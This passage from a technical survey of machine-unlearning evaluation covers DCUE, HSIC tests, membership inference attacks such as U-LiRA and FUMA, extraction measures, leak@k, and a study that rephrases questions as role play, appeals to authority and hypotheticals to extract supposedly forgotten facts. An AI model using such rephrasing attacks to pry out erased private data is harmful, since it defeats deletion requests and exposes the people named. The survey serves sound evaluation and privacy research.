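The subtraction is meant to remove the effect of the retained records. Suppose the unlearned model's distance from the checkpoint is 0.30 on the forget set and 0.22 on the validation data. Neither model trained on the validation data, so the 0.22 is assumed to come from what the unlearned model learned from the retained records. Subtracting it leaves 0.08, which is DCUE's estimate of the distance between the unlearned model and a retrained one.

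Miao and colleagues checked the correction by retraining models and comparing DCUE's p-values with those from a direct comparison. They drew 100 validation sets of 400 examples and used each to test both the original and the retrained model. Across these 200 trials, the two p-values clearly disagreed once for Phi-1.5 and never for Llama2-7B.

They then tested six unlearning methods and found that all of them left the model close to the original. The table gives p-values for Llama2-7B with SimNPO, which usually did best. The last row converts the p-values back into distances using the test's formula.

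| | 2% forgotten | 10% forgotten | 20% forgotten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.0 × 10⁻³³ | 3.9 × 10⁻⁵¹ |
| After SimNPO | 3.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.4 × 10⁻³⁰ | 2.7 × 10⁻⁴² |
| Retrained model | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Reduction in corrected distance after SimNPO | 2% | 5% | 9% |

With the largest forget set, SimNPO raised the p-value by a factor of almost 700 million but reduced the corrected distance by only 9%. No other method did better on either model. The distances therefore support the conclusion that these methods changed little at the settings tested.

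### Where DCUE can go wrong

DCUE requires a checkpoint that was never trained on the forget set. But even a customer's private record may contain an address that is also on a public website. If the checkpoint can already output the address, an unlearned model that can still output it will look similar to the checkpoint and may pass the evaluation.

The second problem is that KS distances do not subtract exactly. If the unlearned model is 0.30 from the checkpoint and the retrained model is 0.22 from it, the distance between those two models can be anything from 0.08 to 0.52. DCUE always reports the smallest possible value. Suppose the models give four core tokens these probabilities:

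- checkpoint: 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5
- retrained model: 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6
- unlearned model: 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4

The unlearned and retrained models are each 0.25 from the checkpoint, in opposite directions, so they are 0.5 apart. If the distance on the validation data is also 0.25, the corrected distance is zero and the unlearned model passes perfectly, even though it has over-unlearned.

DCUE also measures the correction on the unlearned model itself, so general damage can make the result look better. A model that gives almost every correct token a probability near zero will be far from the checkpoint on both datasets. If the distance is 0.7 on each, the corrected distance is again zero. An evaluator would have to test the model's other abilities to detect the damage.

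The validation experiment could not have revealed either problem, because it used only models that had either undergone no unlearning or been completely retrained. It left out partly unlearned, over-unlearned and damaged models, the cases an evaluator most needs to tell apart. A failure on DCUE is therefore stronger evidence than a pass. If the validation data captures the effect of the retained records, the true distance is at least as large as the corrected one.

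Finally, DCUE's p-value, like TOFU's forget quality, comes from the two-sample KS test, so it depends on sample size in the same way. The sample size here is the number of core tokens. With 400 core tokens, a corrected distance of 0.08 gives a p-value of 0.15, which passes. With 4,000, a model equally close to its target gets a p-value of 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ and fails by a wide margin.

The original model's p-values in the table show the same effect, falling by more than 40 orders of magnitude as the forget set grows. But if the number of core tokens grew in proportion to the forget set, the corrected distance shrank by about a fifth. Reporting the distance alongside the p-value would make results from different forget sets easier to compare.

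### Testing for dependence within the forget set

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) propose a test that needs no second model in *Unlearning Evaluation through Subset Statistical Independence*. They argue that training on a group of examples leaves a shared trace in the parameters, which makes the model's internal activations on those examples statistically dependent on one another. Activations on examples the model was not trained on should lack this dependence.

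The test takes a sample from the forget set, splits it at random into two halves of n examples, and records the model's activations on each. It then calculates the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC), a general measure of dependence:

HSIC = Tr(KHLH) ÷ (n − 1)²

K is a table of how similar the activations are for every pair of examples in the first half, and L is the same for the second half. Similarity is e^(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between two sets of activations and σ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. H subtracts the averages, and Tr adds up the diagonal of the resulting table. Broadly, HSIC is high when pairs of examples that are similar in the first half are also similar in the second.

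The evaluator shuffles the second half 200 times, calculating HSIC each time, and then does the same for two reference sets, one that the model certainly trained on and one that it certainly did not. If the 200 values for the forget set are closer to those for the unseen data than to those for the seen data, the sample counts as forgotten.

Zhang and colleagues first tried to recognise the training data of retrained image classifiers. They report F1, which combines the share of "training data" verdicts that are correct with the share of training samples found. A perfect F1 is 1, and always answering "training data" would normally score 0.67 if half the samples were training data. The test scored 0.88 with samples of 400 images and 0.97 with samples of 2,000 on a ResNet-18 network retrained after a tenth of the data was removed from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. It scored 0.61 and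 0.82 on a simpler network, so it was of little use for small samples on that network.

They then applied it to four unlearning methods on ResNet-18. For the retrained model, it classed 94% of forget-set samples as unseen, compared with 83% for a method that trains on random labels and 4% for a method called Unroll. A standard membership inference attack had about the same success against all three models. The random-label model did not match the retrained model's accuracy on the forgotten images, however. It still classified 98.6% of them correctly, compared with 93.3% for the retrained model.

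The theory behind the test is weaker than these results. Researchers normally use HSIC on naturally paired data, such as pictures and their captions, and shuffle the pairs to estimate the value expected when there is no link. Here the two halves have no natural pairing, and the test uses the shuffled values themselves as its statistic. Averaged over all possible shuffles, HSIC equals Tr(KH) × Tr(LH) ÷ (n − 1)³, which depends only on how spread out the activations are within each half. The test may therefore detect that training spreads activations apart, and not that it links examples to one another.

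Their mathematical argument does not settle this. They drop several terms because examples drawn from the two halves are independent, but the same reasoning would also remove the term they keep.

If the test responds to spread, any damage that changes the spread could affect the result. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the test may not distinguish deliberate unlearning from general forgetting. They also report that the result depends on σ and on the choice of reference sets. One randomly chosen pair of sets failed because the training data did not have the higher HSIC.

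They tested the method on image classifiers and image generators, but not on language models. It worked best on classifiers late in training, when the classifiers fit their training images much better than new ones. On CIFAR-10, F1 rose from 0.69 at 10% of training to 0.95 at 80%. Language models often see a pretraining document only once or a few times, which may leave a much weaker signal. Fine-tuning for several passes over a small dataset seems more promising, but the customer's 40 records would be only a tenth of the smallest sample tested.

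## Membership inference as evidence of deletion

Membership inference tests whether a given text was in a model's training data. After successful unlearning, the forget set should look like text the model never trained on, so many evaluators use the test as evidence of deletion. The test also measures a privacy risk. If a hospital trains a model only on the records of cancer patients, anyone who can tell that a person's record was in the training data learns that the person has cancer.

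### From token probabilities to an AUC

The evaluator needs the forget set, comparison texts that the model never trained on, and a way to score each text. Most scores are based on the loss, because training lowers the loss on the texts it uses. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02 to the five tokens of a short record. The table shows this record's results on four scores that Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) describe in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*

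| Score | Calculation | Value for this record |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | Average negative log-probability of all tokens | 1.45 |
| Min-K% | The same average over the K% least probable tokens | 3.11 if K is 40 |
| Compression-adjusted loss | Loss divided by the text's size after compression | 0.036 if that size is 40 bytes |
| Reference-adjusted loss | Loss minus another model's loss on the same text | −0.15 if the other model's loss is 1.60 |

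Min-K% ignores words such as "the", which any model predicts well, and focuses on the names and numbers that a model is unlikely to predict unless it trained on them. The two adjusted scores correct for texts that every model predicts easily, such as repetitive ones.

The evaluator then calculates the AUC, which here is the chance that a random forget-set text has a lower score than a random comparison text. Suppose four comparison texts have losses of 1.5, 2.0, 2.4 and 2.8 and, for simplicity, that unlearning does not change these losses.

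| Model | Losses on four forget-set texts | Pairs in which the forget-set text is lower | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.4, 0.6, 0.9, 1.9 | 15 of 16 | 0.94 |
| Unlearned | 1.4, 1.9, 2.5, 2.7 | 9 of 16 | 0.56 |
| Over-unlearned | 4.0, 5.0, 6.0, 7.0 | 0 of 16 | 0.00 |

An attacker can also identify the forget set when the over-unlearned model's AUC is 0, by guessing that the texts with the highest losses, rather than the lowest, were in the training data.

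### PrivLeak and its baseline

MUSE converts the AUC into a score called PrivLeak:

PrivLeak = (AUC of the unlearned model − AUC of the retrained model) ÷ AUC of the retrained model

Lee and colleagues use Min-K% and calculate the AUC in the opposite direction, as the chance that the forget-set text has the higher score. The original model's AUC is therefore close to 0, and an over-unlearned model's can approach 1. A PrivLeak between −5% and 5% counts as a pass.

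On MUSE's news articles, the retrained model had an AUC of 0.47. The other AUCs in the table follow from that figure and the published PrivLeak scores. The last column shows the result an evaluator without a retrained model would get by assuming a baseline AUC of 0.5.

| Model | AUC | PrivLeak | PrivLeak with an assumed baseline of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.00 | −99.8% | −99.8% |
| Retrained | 0.47 | 0% | −6% |
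| Gradient ascent | 0.49 | 5.2% | −1% |
| NPO | 0.58 | 24.4% | 17% |
| Gradient ascent with retain-set training | 0.98 | 108.1% | 96% |

With the assumed baseline, the retrained model fails and the gradient ascent model passes, even though its utility score is zero. It probably predicts all text so badly that membership inference can no longer separate the two groups. With the correct baseline it fails, but by only 0.2 points, so PrivLeak should be reported with a utility score.

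Lee and colleagues divided the news articles at random, which keeps the true baseline close to 0.5. With less carefully matched texts, assuming a baseline of 0.5 could produce a much larger error.

An evaluator who concludes from an AUC near 0.5 that the data is gone assumes that the comparison texts differ from the forget set only in that the model was not trained on them, that the attack could detect the forget set before unlearning, and that no individual texts remain exposed despite the average result.

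### Comparison texts that do not match

Duan and colleagues measured how much the choice of comparison texts affects the results of membership inference attacks on Pythia, a family of openly available models trained on a public dataset called the Pile. The Pile's creators had set aside a random test portion, which provides well-matched comparison texts. The table gives AUCs for the 12-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia articles. No unlearning took place, and only the comparison texts differ between rows.

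| Comparison texts | Loss | Min-K% | Compression-adjusted | Reference-adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Articles from the Pile's test portion | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Only those that share few phrases with the training data | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Articles created from August 2023 onwards | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.80 |

The training articles all date from before March 2020. Later articles contain new names and topics, and on average only 13.9% of their seven-word sequences also appear in the training data, compared with 39.3% for the matched articles. An attack that appears to identify training data may therefore be detecting the age of the articles.

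The same problem can make an evaluation of unlearning fail a correct model or pass a faulty one. Suppose the company in the customer example compares the 40 deleted records with records of customers who joined after it changed its forms. A retrained model might predict the old forms better because it trained on many other old forms, giving the membership inference test an AUC of 0.7. A correctly unlearned model would also score 0.7 and appear to retain the deleted records, while an over-unlearned model that scored 0.5 would appear to have been unlearned correctly.

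The surest remedy is for the company to hold back a random sample of records before training, when it doesn't yet know whether anyone will ask for deletion. If it did not, Duan and colleagues suggest checking whether the candidate texts share about as many phrases with the training data as held-out texts do. This check needs access to the training data, so it is of little use to an outside auditor.

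*OpenUnlearning* did not use membership inference attacks to choose each method's settings because these attacks require matched held-out data and a retrained model.

### Attacks that cannot detect the original model

With matched comparison texts, the attacks on Pythia barely worked. Across the whole Pile, the AUC for the largest model was 0.51 using the loss and 0.56 using the best of the five attacks. If these texts were a forget set, the original model would nearly pass a membership inference test before any unlearning.

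Duan and colleagues give two reasons why membership inference is difficult on language models. First, developers usually train on a huge pretraining dataset only about once, which leaves little trace of most documents. In a separate set of models trained on the same data several times, attack success rose with the number of passes. Second, unseen documents share many phrases with training documents, which makes the two harder to tell apart.

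Stronger attacks do better, but not by enough to make a null result convincing evidence of deletion. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes and Shumailov, 2025) used many reference models to attack language models of 10 million to one billion parameters. The attacks detected pretraining data, but their AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2024) found that membership inference works on language models only when the tester combines evidence from multiple documents. That could help a newspaper with thousands of articles, but would be less useful to someone with a single blog post.

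Fine-tuning on the same texts several times leaves a much stronger signal. On MUSE's news articles, the attack separated the original model's training texts from unseen ones almost perfectly. A fall from near-perfect separation to the retrained model's AUC is evidence that the forget set has lost influence, whereas a fall from 0.52 to 0.50 provides almost none.

Membership scores also depend heavily on exact wording. Duan and colleagues set a loss threshold that flagged 10% of genuine unseen texts as training data, then replaced a single token in each training text with a random one. The threshold flagged none of the altered training texts. When they replaced 5% of the tokens with words of similar meaning, it flagged about 2%. An unlearning method that makes the original wording less probable could therefore pass a membership test while the model still gives the same address or diagnosis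 in other words.

### Individuals hidden by the average

Suppose an attacker can identify one of a customer's 40 records with certainty, while the other 39 look exactly like unseen records. The attack's AUC is 1/40 × 1 + 39/40 × 0.5, or about 0.51, and the evaluator would probably conclude that the customer is protected.

A population attack applies one rule to every text, such as treating any loss below 1.5 as a sign of training. A per-example attack has a separate rule for each text, which helps because some texts are much harder to predict than others. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, developed a per-example attack for unlearning called U-LiRA. It uses shadow models, which are models the evaluator trains in the same way as the model under test, but on data the evaluator controls. For each text, the attack has four steps:

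1. Train one group of shadow models on data that includes the text, then apply the unlearning method to remove it.
2. Train another group without the text.
3. Record every shadow model's loss on the text, or a similar score, and fit a bell curve to each group.
4. See which curve gives the higher likelihood to the score of the model under test.

Suppose the shadow models that never trained on a customer's record have an average loss of 2.0 on it, those that unlearned it have an average of 2.4, and both curves have a standard deviation of 0.2. The model under test has a loss of 2.36. This is 0.2 standard deviations from the unlearned average and 1.8 from the never-trained average, so the loss is about five times as likely under the unlearned curve. If the two possibilities were equally likely beforehand, there is now an 83% chance that the record was in the training data. A population attack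 would not flag 2.36 as unusual if losses on other records range from 1 to 4.

Hayes and colleagues first tested U-LiRA on small image classifiers. They trained 256 classifiers on random halves of the CIFAR-10 photographs and applied each unlearning method to 40 forget sets per classifier, for a total of 10,240 unlearned models. Before unlearning, U-LiRA and the best population attack were both right more than 78% of the time. After the two strongest unlearning methods, the population attack was right less than 55% of the time, but U-LiRA's margin over guessing was two to three times the population attack's. Both attacks ranked the methods in a similar order, so an attack that needs less compute may be good enough for comparing methods even if it understates the remaining risk.

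The average also hid the fact that every method left some forgotten images easier to identify than before unlearning. One method that combines gradient ascent with training on the retain set also increased the attack's success on nearly 70% of the retained images.

The researchers then fine-tuned PaLM 2, a Google language model, on 1,000 ordinary examples and 300 invented ones: 100 random strings, 100 pieces of personal information and 100 false or harmful answers. They unlearned one of these three groups at a time. U-LiRA's accuracy stayed at 80% or more for the personal information and the false or harmful answers, and was much higher than the population attack's.

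This result may overstate how much of the forget set remained. The comparison models had trained on none of the invented examples, whereas the unlearned models had trained on both the forget set and the 200 examples they were supposed to keep. A model retrained without the forget set would still have trained on those 200, so they may account for some of the difference that U-LiRA detected.

*Attribute-to-Delete* (2024) connects U-LiRA with the formal definition of unlearning. If a method meets the (ε, δ) bound, no attack of this kind can be right more often than ½e^ε + δ. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.001, the limit is 55.4%, so an attack that is reliably right 60% of the time shows that the method does not meet the bound. An accuracy below the limit does not prove that the method meets it.

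### Two questions that U-LiRA combines

Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* that U-LiRA does not properly separate privacy from closeness to retraining. Suppose unlearning raises a model's loss on every customer record from 2.0 to 2.4, including records it never trained on. The model clearly differs from a retrained one, but an attacker who has only the unlearned model cannot use the loss to tell which records were in the training data.

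The RULI framework measures privacy by comparing models that trained on a text and then unlearned it with models that never trained on it but unlearned other data. It measures closeness to retraining by comparing the models that unlearned the text with models that never trained on it and underwent no unlearning.

RULI also targets the examples that a model has memorised most strongly and mixes them with ordinary ones in the forget set. Naderloui and colleagues found that unlearning these vulnerable examples on their own often protected them better. They suspect that the average update in a mixed batch is too small for the vulnerable ones.

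A membership inference attack can be measured by the share of forgotten examples it identifies when it wrongly flags only 1% of unseen ones. For an unlearning method based on gradient ascent, this share was at least 20% on two image datasets and up to 54% on short text sequences from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. At 54%, an attacker testing 1,000 forgotten sequences and 1,000 unseen ones could identify 540 of the forgotten sequences while wrongly flagging 10 unseen ones.

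These rates apply to examples chosen for their vulnerability, so most forgotten data is probably less exposed. The worst cases still matter to a company answering a deletion request, because each person has an individual right to erasure.

### Why shadow models can cost more than retraining

Training a shadow model takes about as much computing power as training the model under test. In the image experiment, U-LiRA used 128 shadow models that had unlearned each image and 128 that had never trained on it, although many images shared the same models. *Attribute-to-Delete* used a smaller version with 50 base models instead of 256. A developer could train the missing reference model with about a fiftieth of the computing power needed to train those 50.

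Unlike a single retrained model, shadow models still provide an estimate of how much the results vary by chance. They are most useful for studying an unlearning method on small models or short fine-tuning runs. Zhang and colleagues point out that the original training setup or enough suitable data is often unavailable, so an outsider may be unable to train shadow models at all.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Lifecycle Unlearning Commitment Management* that checking unlearning should not take more computation than the retraining that unlearning is meant to avoid. Their method, Interpolated Approximate Measurement (IAM), needs the original model and as few as one existing shadow model that was not trained on the text. The original model shows how a model responds to text it has fitted, and the shadow model shows how one responds to text it has not seen.

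IAM scores each text from 0 to 1, where 1 means the unlearned model responds to it like the original model and 0 means it responds like the shadow model. In a simplified version, if the loss on a text is 0.5 for the original model, 2.5 for the shadow model and 1.5 for the unlearned model, the score is 0.5. The full method creates a series of intermediate responses, fits a probability distribution at each level, and calculates the probability that a response from each distribution would be lower than the one observed. The score is a weighted average of these probabilities. A graded score suits approximate unlearning better than a yes-or-no verdict because a text's influence may be only partly gone.

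In a test on CIFAR-100, another set of small photographs, IAM was better than several established attacks at recognising images that had been exactly removed, when each method had only one shadow model. Wang and colleagues also applied IAM to large language models, and found with it incomplete removal and damage to retained data in existing unlearning methods.

IAM takes little compute because it uses the shadow model as a stand-in reference. If the shadow model is weaker than the model under test, or trained on different data, its loss may be a poor estimate of the floor. IAM also seems unable to detect over-unlearning of the forget set. If the unlearned model's loss in the simplified example rose to 4.0, the score would be about 0, the same as for complete unlearning.

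### Traces left by unlearning itself

In the PaLM 2 experiment, one method over-unlearned the random strings. They were hardest to identify after two passes of unlearning, then became easier to identify as their losses grew abnormally large. By the tenth pass, the attack was as accurate as it had been before unlearning.

Hayes and colleagues tried to prevent this by excluding each string from further unlearning once its loss passed the average for models that had never trained on it. U-LiRA's accuracy still exceeded 75%. The losses of many excluded strings kept rising, probably because unlearning the remaining strings lowered the probability the model gave to any random string. A developer therefore cannot rely on stopping at the right point for each text, even with a good estimate of that point.

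In *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks*, Deepak, Mou and colleagues (2025) tried to identify which items a developer had deliberately unlearned. Their evaluation, FUMA (Forensic Unlearning Membership Attacks), looks for signs of the unlearning process without having to extract the forgotten information. They tested four common types of unlearning on 258 language models and identified forget-set examples with up to 99% accuracy.

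That figure is the best result, not a typical one, but it shows that an attacker can learn what a developer tried to remove from a model even if the model no longer outputs it. Suppose someone asks a company to unlearn an article about an old criminal conviction. An attacker with a list of candidate articles might identify that one because the model responds to it abnormally. A model retrained without the article would not show this abnormality because it would never have undergone unlearning.

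### Membership inference as a game

Many of these problems arise because the AUC has no fixed value for perfect unlearning. In *Towards Reliable Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation*, Tu, Hu and Ma (2024) address this with a type of game that cryptographers use to define security. They randomly divide the data into a retain set, a forget set and a test set the same size as the forget set. One player trains a model on the retain and forget sets, then unlearns the forget set. The other player, the attacker, receives examples from either the forget set or the test set and guesses which set they came from.

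The attacker's advantage is the difference between how often it answers "forget set" for examples from the forget set and how often it does so for examples from the test set, averaged over every possible division of the data. Unlearning Quality is 1 minus the advantage of the best attacker. A retrained model scores exactly 1, even against a biased attacker, because each example is in the forget set as often as it is in the test set.

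Testing every division of the data is impossible, so Tu and colleagues propose using two, with the forget and test sets swapped. Suppose an attack tends to label short records as forgotten, and the forget set contains more of them. On a retrained model, the attack might label 60% of the forget set and 30% of the test set as forgotten, an apparent advantage of 0.3. Swapping the sets does not affect the retrained model, which trained on neither, so the difference becomes −0.3 and the average is zero. For an unlearned model, the differences might be 0.5 and −0.1. Their average, 0.2, is the advantage that remains after the bias cancels.

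The swap removes the need for perfectly matched comparison texts and for a retrained model, but it requires training a second model on the retain set and the former test set, which takes about as much compute as retraining. Tu and colleagues suggest running the test at a small scale, because the ranking of methods stayed the same when they varied the dataset size. All their experiments used image classifiers, so it is uncertain whether the ranking is also stable for language models.

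They also prove that a method meeting an (ε, δ) bound must have a high Unlearning Quality. If ε is 0.1 and δ is negligible, no attacker's advantage can exceed 0.10. In their experiments, quality fell as ε rose, as expected, but the values of ε were 50, 150 and 600. Once ε exceeds about 1.1, the proven bound allows any advantage, so these experiments don't test it.

Unlearning Quality can disagree sharply with the ordinary AUC. In models trained without differential privacy, the AUC was 0.62 with no unlearning and 0.76 after SSD, a method that weakens the parameters most important to the forget set. SSD was therefore worse than no unlearning by AUC, but its Unlearning Quality was 0.89, the highest of any method except retraining. Tu and colleagues count this high rank in their metric's favour because SSD was the most recent method they tested, but being recent is weak evidence that it unlearned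 best.

The game still depends on the strength of the available attacks. The classifier with no unlearning applied had an Unlearning Quality of 0.59, well above zero, which Tu and colleagues attribute partly to weak attacks.

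## Extraction tests and leak rates

In an extraction test, the evaluator tries to elicit the forgotten text or fact by prompting the unlearned model, and records how often, or how completely, it appears in the answers. A membership inference test, by contrast, can show that a record was probably in the training data without producing any of its contents.

Extraction tests give the most direct evidence of whether a model still discloses what it was meant to unlearn. A disclosure is evidence against the claim that the model matches a retrained one only to the extent that a retrained model would have been less likely to produce it.

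### How much help the model needs

Suppose the forget set contains a question about Ilse Varga with the answer "Her father kept bees and sold honey at the market", and that each of the answer's ten words is one token.

In a verbatim continuation test, the evaluator supplies the start of a forget-set text and compares the model's continuation with the real one, by exact match or by ROUGE. Given the first five words, the original model continues "sold honey at the market" and has a ROUGE-L recall of 1. A retrained model might continue "sold honey to the neighbours". This scores 0.6 because three of the five real words appear in order, even though the model's training data contained nothing about Varga.

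Extraction strength measures how much of the text the evaluator has to supply. Let n be the length of the text, and k the smallest number of opening tokens from which the model reproduces all the rest exactly. Then

extraction strength = 1 − k/n.

The original model needs only the question, so k is 0 and its extraction strength is 1. Suppose the unlearned model answers the bare question wrongly but completes the sentence correctly after "Her father kept". Its extraction strength is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7, which an evaluator who checked only the bare question would miss. A retrained model might complete only the last two words, for a score of 0.2. This floor is above zero because the ends of many sentences are easy to predict.

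The adversarial compression ratio (ACR) allows any prompt, including a meaningless string that a search program has found:

ACR = tokens in the text ÷ tokens in the shortest prompt that makes the model output exactly that text.

If a 12-token prompt produces a 60-token passage, the ratio is 5. A ratio well above 1 is strong evidence that the model has stored the passage, because the prompt is too short to contain it. Very predictable text is an exception, since any competent model can count from one to a hundred after a short prompt. The search may miss the shortest prompt, so the true ratio can be higher than the measured one.

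*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* cites an earlier finding about the model that Eldan and Russinovich fine-tuned to forget Harry Potter. Fine-tuning lowered the model's Familiarity score by 77% but left its ACR for Harry Potter text unchanged. The model wrote differently in ordinary use, but prompts as short as before could still make it reproduce the text.

The researchers' own ACR results come from the WMDP experiment described earlier, in which NPO looked better or worse than no unlearning depending on whether the model had to pick a letter or write the answer. WMDP answers are a poor target for this measure because they can be as short as one letter. A prompt longer than the answer may simply contain it, which is impossible when a 12-token prompt produces 60 tokens. The researchers recommend using memorisation as a strict criterion. If a training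 text still meets it after unlearning, they conclude that unlearning failed, but if the text doesn't meet it, they treat the result as inconclusive.

### Asking more than once

Evaluators usually test models with greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token and so gives the same answer every time. Deployed chatbots usually pick tokens at random according to their probabilities, so a user who asks again can get a different answer. If each answer independently has a 2% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak in 100 answers is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%.

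An average leak rate of 2% does not always grow like this. If 2 questions in 100 produce a leak every time and the other 98 never do, the average is also 2%, and it stays at 2% however often the evaluator asks. The evaluator needs many answers to each question to tell these cases apart.

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, propose a measure for this. Each answer gets a score between 0 and 1 for how much it reveals. If S₁ to S_k are the scores of k independent answers to the same question, then

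leak@k = E[max(S₁, …, S_k)],

which is the expected score of the most revealing answer. To estimate it, the evaluator generates at least k answers and averages the highest score over every possible group of k. Suppose five answers score 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. Their average, 0.38, is the estimate of leak@1. Of the ten possible pairs, four have a highest score of 0.9, three of 0.5 and three of 0.2, so the estimate of leak@2 is 0.57. Reisizadeh and colleagues generated 200 answers per question and calculated leak@k for k up to 128.

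The result also depends on how the model samples. A higher temperature evens out the probabilities of the possible next tokens. Top-p restricts the choice to the most probable tokens whose combined probability reaches p. On TOFU, leakage barely grew with k when top-p was 0.2, even at a temperature of 1, presumably because the model seldom had more than one or two tokens to choose from. When top-p was 1, leakage grew with k even at a temperature of 0.2. Reisizadeh and colleagues suggest that the main obstacle to leakage is often an unlikely first token. Once the model picks the first token of a forgotten answer, the rest become highly probable.

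### Results on TOFU, MUSE and WMDP

The table shows leak@k for a one-billion-parameter Llama model on TOFU, with temperature and top-p set to 1. Another language model scored each answer 1 if it implied the true answer and 0 otherwise.

| Model | 1 answer | 16 answers | 128 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.288 | 0.723 | 0.886 |
| Retrained | 0.169 | 0.447 | 0.622 |
| GradDiff | 0.261 | 0.653 | 0.835 |
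| NPO | 0.206 | 0.558 | 0.745 |
| NPO with an entropy penalty | 0.246 | 0.589 | 0.764 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.373 | 0.552 |
| LoUK | 0.049 | 0.288 | 0.602 |
| PMC | 0.010 | 0.070 | 0.149 |
| RULE | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.041 |

The retrained model never saw the forgotten authors, but when it answered each question 128 times, at least one answer counted as correct for 62% of the questions. The floor for the leak rate therefore rises steeply with the number of attempts.

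Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that almost all existing methods fail to achieve true forgetting. The table supports this for GradDiff and the two plain NPO variants, which leak more than the retrained model at every k. With one answer per question, NPO closes 69% of the gap between the original model's score and the retrained model's, but with 128 answers it closes only 53%. Repeated sampling thus revealed some influence of the data that single answers did not. BLUR-NPO and LoUK, however, leak less than the retrained model at every k, so their rising scores are not evidence that they kept the data.

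RULE, the researchers' own method, samples answers from the model in each round and adds the leaking answers to the forget set. Its score of 0.041 after 128 answers is excellent for non-disclosure. But a retrained model would give a correct answer about 15 times as often, so RULE has over-unlearned.

The leaks were also concentrated in certain questions. With BLUR-NPO, 55% of questions leaked at least once in 128 answers. Almost all of them would have if every question had the average 10.9% chance of leaking per answer.

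Scoring errors accumulate the same way leaks do. If the scoring model has an independent 1% chance of wrongly flagging each harmless answer, it will flag at least one of 128 about 72% of the time. These false flags may account for part of the retrained model's 0.622.

On MUSE's news articles, the score was ROUGE recall against short reference answers. The original model's score rose from 0.38 with one attempt to 0.97 with 128, and NPO's rose from 0.23 to 0.94. The gap between them shrank from 0.15 to 0.03 because both were approaching the maximum, so a very large k can hide a real difference. One question was about the new number of a Polish bus route, previously 666. The retrained model produced the correct answer, 669, within 64 attempts. A lucky guess is plausible because 669 is so close to the number in the question.

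On WMDP's biology questions, RMU leaked more as researchers sampled more answers, in both multiple-choice and free-form tests. NPO's multiple-choice score stayed at 26% regardless of the number of samples. When the researchers added a fifth option for not knowing, the NPO model chose it more than 90% of the time, and its written answers were gibberish. Repeated multiple-choice tests are especially hard to interpret because a model that guesses at random among four options has a 94% chance of picking the right one within ten attempts, so RMU's written answers are better evidence of leakage.

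### Changing the question

An attacker can also rephrase a question until the model answers it. Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* and described the study in a Microsoft Research blog post, *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026).

Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on all 200 TOFU authors and applied six unlearning methods. Two of these, SPUL and ICUL, add material to the prompt and leave the parameters unchanged. Both had a forget quality below 0.01 with 20 authors to forget, so the team attacked only the other four methods, which change the parameters. Three of those four, NPO, SimNPO and AltPO, had a forget quality of 0.919 to 0.999 for every size of forget set.

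The attacks used the 40 questions about two forgotten authors. A separate language model rewrote each question in eight styles, including role play, appeals to authority, hypothetical scenarios and multiple choice. When an attempt failed, it revised the prompt and tried again. An eight-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on TOFU scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how much of the stored answer it revealed. Any score above 0.2 counted as a successful attack.

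| Method | Forget quality, two authors | Attack success, least effective style | Attack success, most effective style | Average attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 47.5% | 87.5% | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 50.0% | 85.0% | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 45.0% | 90.0% | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 70.0% | 95.0% | 84.3% |

The "unprotected base model" averaged 87.5%. Gupta and colleagues do not define this term, but it probably means the original model, fine-tuned on all the authors, before any unlearning. They conclude that high forget quality can create a false sense of security.

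They needed a retrained model to calculate forget quality, but they report no attack on one, so nobody can tell how much of the 72.8% comes from retained knowledge. If the same attacks would succeed 20% of the time against a retrained model, NPO has closed only 22% of the gap in attack success between the original model and the retrained one. If they would succeed 70% of the time, it has closed 84%. In that case, the high forget quality and high attack success would be consistent, because the attacks would succeed about as often against an unlearned model that behaves like a retrained one.

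The true floor could be fairly high. The judge's scores correlated with ROUGE-L at 0.924, and in the original TOFU experiments, a Llama model that had not yet trained on any of the authors had an average ROUGE score of 0.36 on questions about them, well above 0.2. This result does not establish the floor, because the model was different and the judge's scale is not the same as ROUGE's, but it suggests that a model with no knowledge of the authors could exceed the threshold on many questions.

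Prompts that asked the question directly, with little disguise, succeeded 77.5% to 82.5% of the time. Role play and appeals to authority did only slightly better on average. Most of the gap between forget quality and attack success therefore probably comes from the two metrics measuring different things. Forget quality compares the probabilities that two models give to fixed answers, whereas the judge scores what one model writes. Having the same judge score the model's answers to the unaltered questions would show how much the attacks contributed.

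The study also translated the questions into seven languages, without any attack. Only 33 of 1,116 replies (2.95%) had a ROUGE-L score above 0.3, and none of those were in Arabic, Hindi or Japanese. If the replies were scored against English answers, a correct reply in Japanese would share almost no words with the answer, so these zeros may be weak evidence of forgetting. Gupta and colleagues warn against comparing this rate directly with the attack success rates.

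### Errors by the judge

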